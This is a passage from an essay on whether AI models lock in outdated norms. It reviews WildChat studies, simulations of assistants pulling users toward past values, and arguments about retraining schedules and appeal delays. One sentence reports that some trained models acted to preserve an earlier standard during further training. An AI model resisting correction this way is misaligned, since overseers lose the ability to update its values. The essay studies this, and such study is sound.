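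The results were mixed. On the main measure, diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes that could be tested. A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

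Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Even if new versions did cause them, a narrower range of topics would not amount to lock-in, because users could write about fewer moral questions and still change their minds about all of them. The analysis also doesn't follow any standard that an institution had replaced.

### Later tests and criticism

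WildChat's users may also be unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared them with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat has far too many highly proficient users to represent the public. Over six months, Copilot users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because later arrivals behaved differently from earlier ones. A population's messages can therefore show a trend even if no individual changes. This criticism applies more to the population results in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* than to its analysis of individual users, where the evidence was already weaker.

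*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests. Most settled into fixed habits within a handful of conversations, but users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment again. A change of model can therefore loosen habits as well as reinforce them. However, the finding concerns the wording of requests and is weak evidence about values.

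Simulations with only AI agents may exaggerate convergence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of AI agents lost diversity while revising stories, whereas groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites work showing that interaction with AI can amplify people's small initial biases, so including people does not guarantee that a group will avoid convergence.

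Training seems able to reduce one part of the feedback loop, the tendency of models to treat repetition as new evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models artificial reports, each marked as either a new observation or a repetition of an earlier one. With ordinary training, eight repetitions that added no new information shifted the models' answers by about as much as a move from 50% to 73% confidence. Training that penalised such shifts cut them by about 90%, and the models still responded to new observations. If fifty later decisions quote a March ruling, a model trained this way might count the ruling once instead of fifty-one times. It would need to know which decisions merely repeat another, and a record of the rulings each decision relies on could provide that information.

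The theoretical work closest to modelling an overruling is *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). It simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards that estimate. When the norms around them changed suddenly, the population took longer to adapt if the assistants had more influence. Recovery was slowest when influential assistants were also slow to update their estimates.

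Their equations for a gradual change in norms show the trade-off exactly. Let α be the strength of the assistant's influence and λ the speed at which it updates. Compared with somebody who has no assistant, the user lags behind the changing norm by a factor of

1 + α/λ.

With α = 0.5, the user lags six times as far behind when λ = 0.1 and twice as far behind when λ = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap", in which users keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even though both disagree with everyone else.

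The pull towards the past is an assumption of this model, so the simulations can't show that real assistants exert it. The equations imply that after a single change, one user and one assistant will both eventually reach the new norm if the user keeps learning from the world, though partial influence delays this, as in the copying model. But in one simulation, a strongly influenced population was still far from the new norm 120 steps after the change. A long enough delay may harm the people who live through it as much as lock-in would.

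### Replies, and the case for delay

One update can reach every copy of a model at once, which is the most practical reply to the fear of lock-in. Retraining thousands of officials takes months, whereas a developer can send the September rule to every purchasing agent overnight. In the copying model, giving all the AI models the new standard ends the old one in the next round. People who follow the AI models then switch too, so the deference that had slowed the change now speeds it up. In the case of Meta's police cartoon, a single wrong entry kept removing copies of the cartoon, but only that entry needed to be fixed.

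Someone still has to update the system. Crootof recommends enforceable requirements for regular retraining, with a dedicated budget, and cites legal scholar Eugene Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years. A fixed schedule works for attitudes that change gradually, but poorly for overrulings. If reversals came at random times in a three-year cycle, the average wait for an update would be eighteen months, so it would be better to update the system whenever a ruling is overturned. Even then, the update may not fully work, because trained models in some experiments have acted to preserve an earlier standard during further training. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) also predicts that more capable models will be harder to steer.

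Human officials also apply old rules, so the fair comparison is with them rather than with perfect compliance. Facebook's moderators worked for three years without the exception for discussing prisoners' conditions. To include such people in the copying model, suppose that those who don't follow the AI models still apply the old standard in a share *h* of their rulings. As long as *a* and *b* are below 1, the share of all rulings that apply the old standard eventually settles at *h*, whatever their exact values. If 10% of independent human rulings still follow the March rule, 10% of all rulings eventually will too. Automation that merely copies therefore changes how long the transition takes, but the final share of rulings under the old standard depends on how well independent people apply the new one. This is a good reason to keep some people deciding cases on their own and to make sure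 they have read the new ruling.

There is also a case for keeping some old standards, because people plan around them, as Dubuque's bondholders did. Crootof treats stability and change as equally necessary to law's legitimacy, and notes that societies sometimes entrench rules deliberately, as in a constitution. This supports a transition period that the board chooses and announces, but not a delay caused by a company forgetting to retrain its model, because nobody decided whom that delay should protect or when it should end.

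Updating too quickly also causes problems when a higher body soon reverses the new ruling. If the association's appeals panel restores the March rule in December, a developer that retrained every agent in September has to retrain them again, and suppliers who renegotiated their terms have to renegotiate them. Rulings made between September and December may also have entered the training data, and their labels would now be out of date. Markou's defence of slow procedure applies here, because the time an appeal takes lets people keep a norm while somebody challenges it, and change it only if the challenge succeeds.

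How long to wait depends on how hard the update would be to undo. From the day of the September decision, the purchasing agent can ask before it accepts discounts, because a needless question takes the retailer only a minute and an instruction in the prompt is easy to remove. Retraining the weights can wait until the deadline for appeals has passed, provided the instruction works in the meantime. More caution would make sense if the board had lifted a prohibition, because if the new permission is reversed after three months, an agent that has made a large payment under it may not get the money back.
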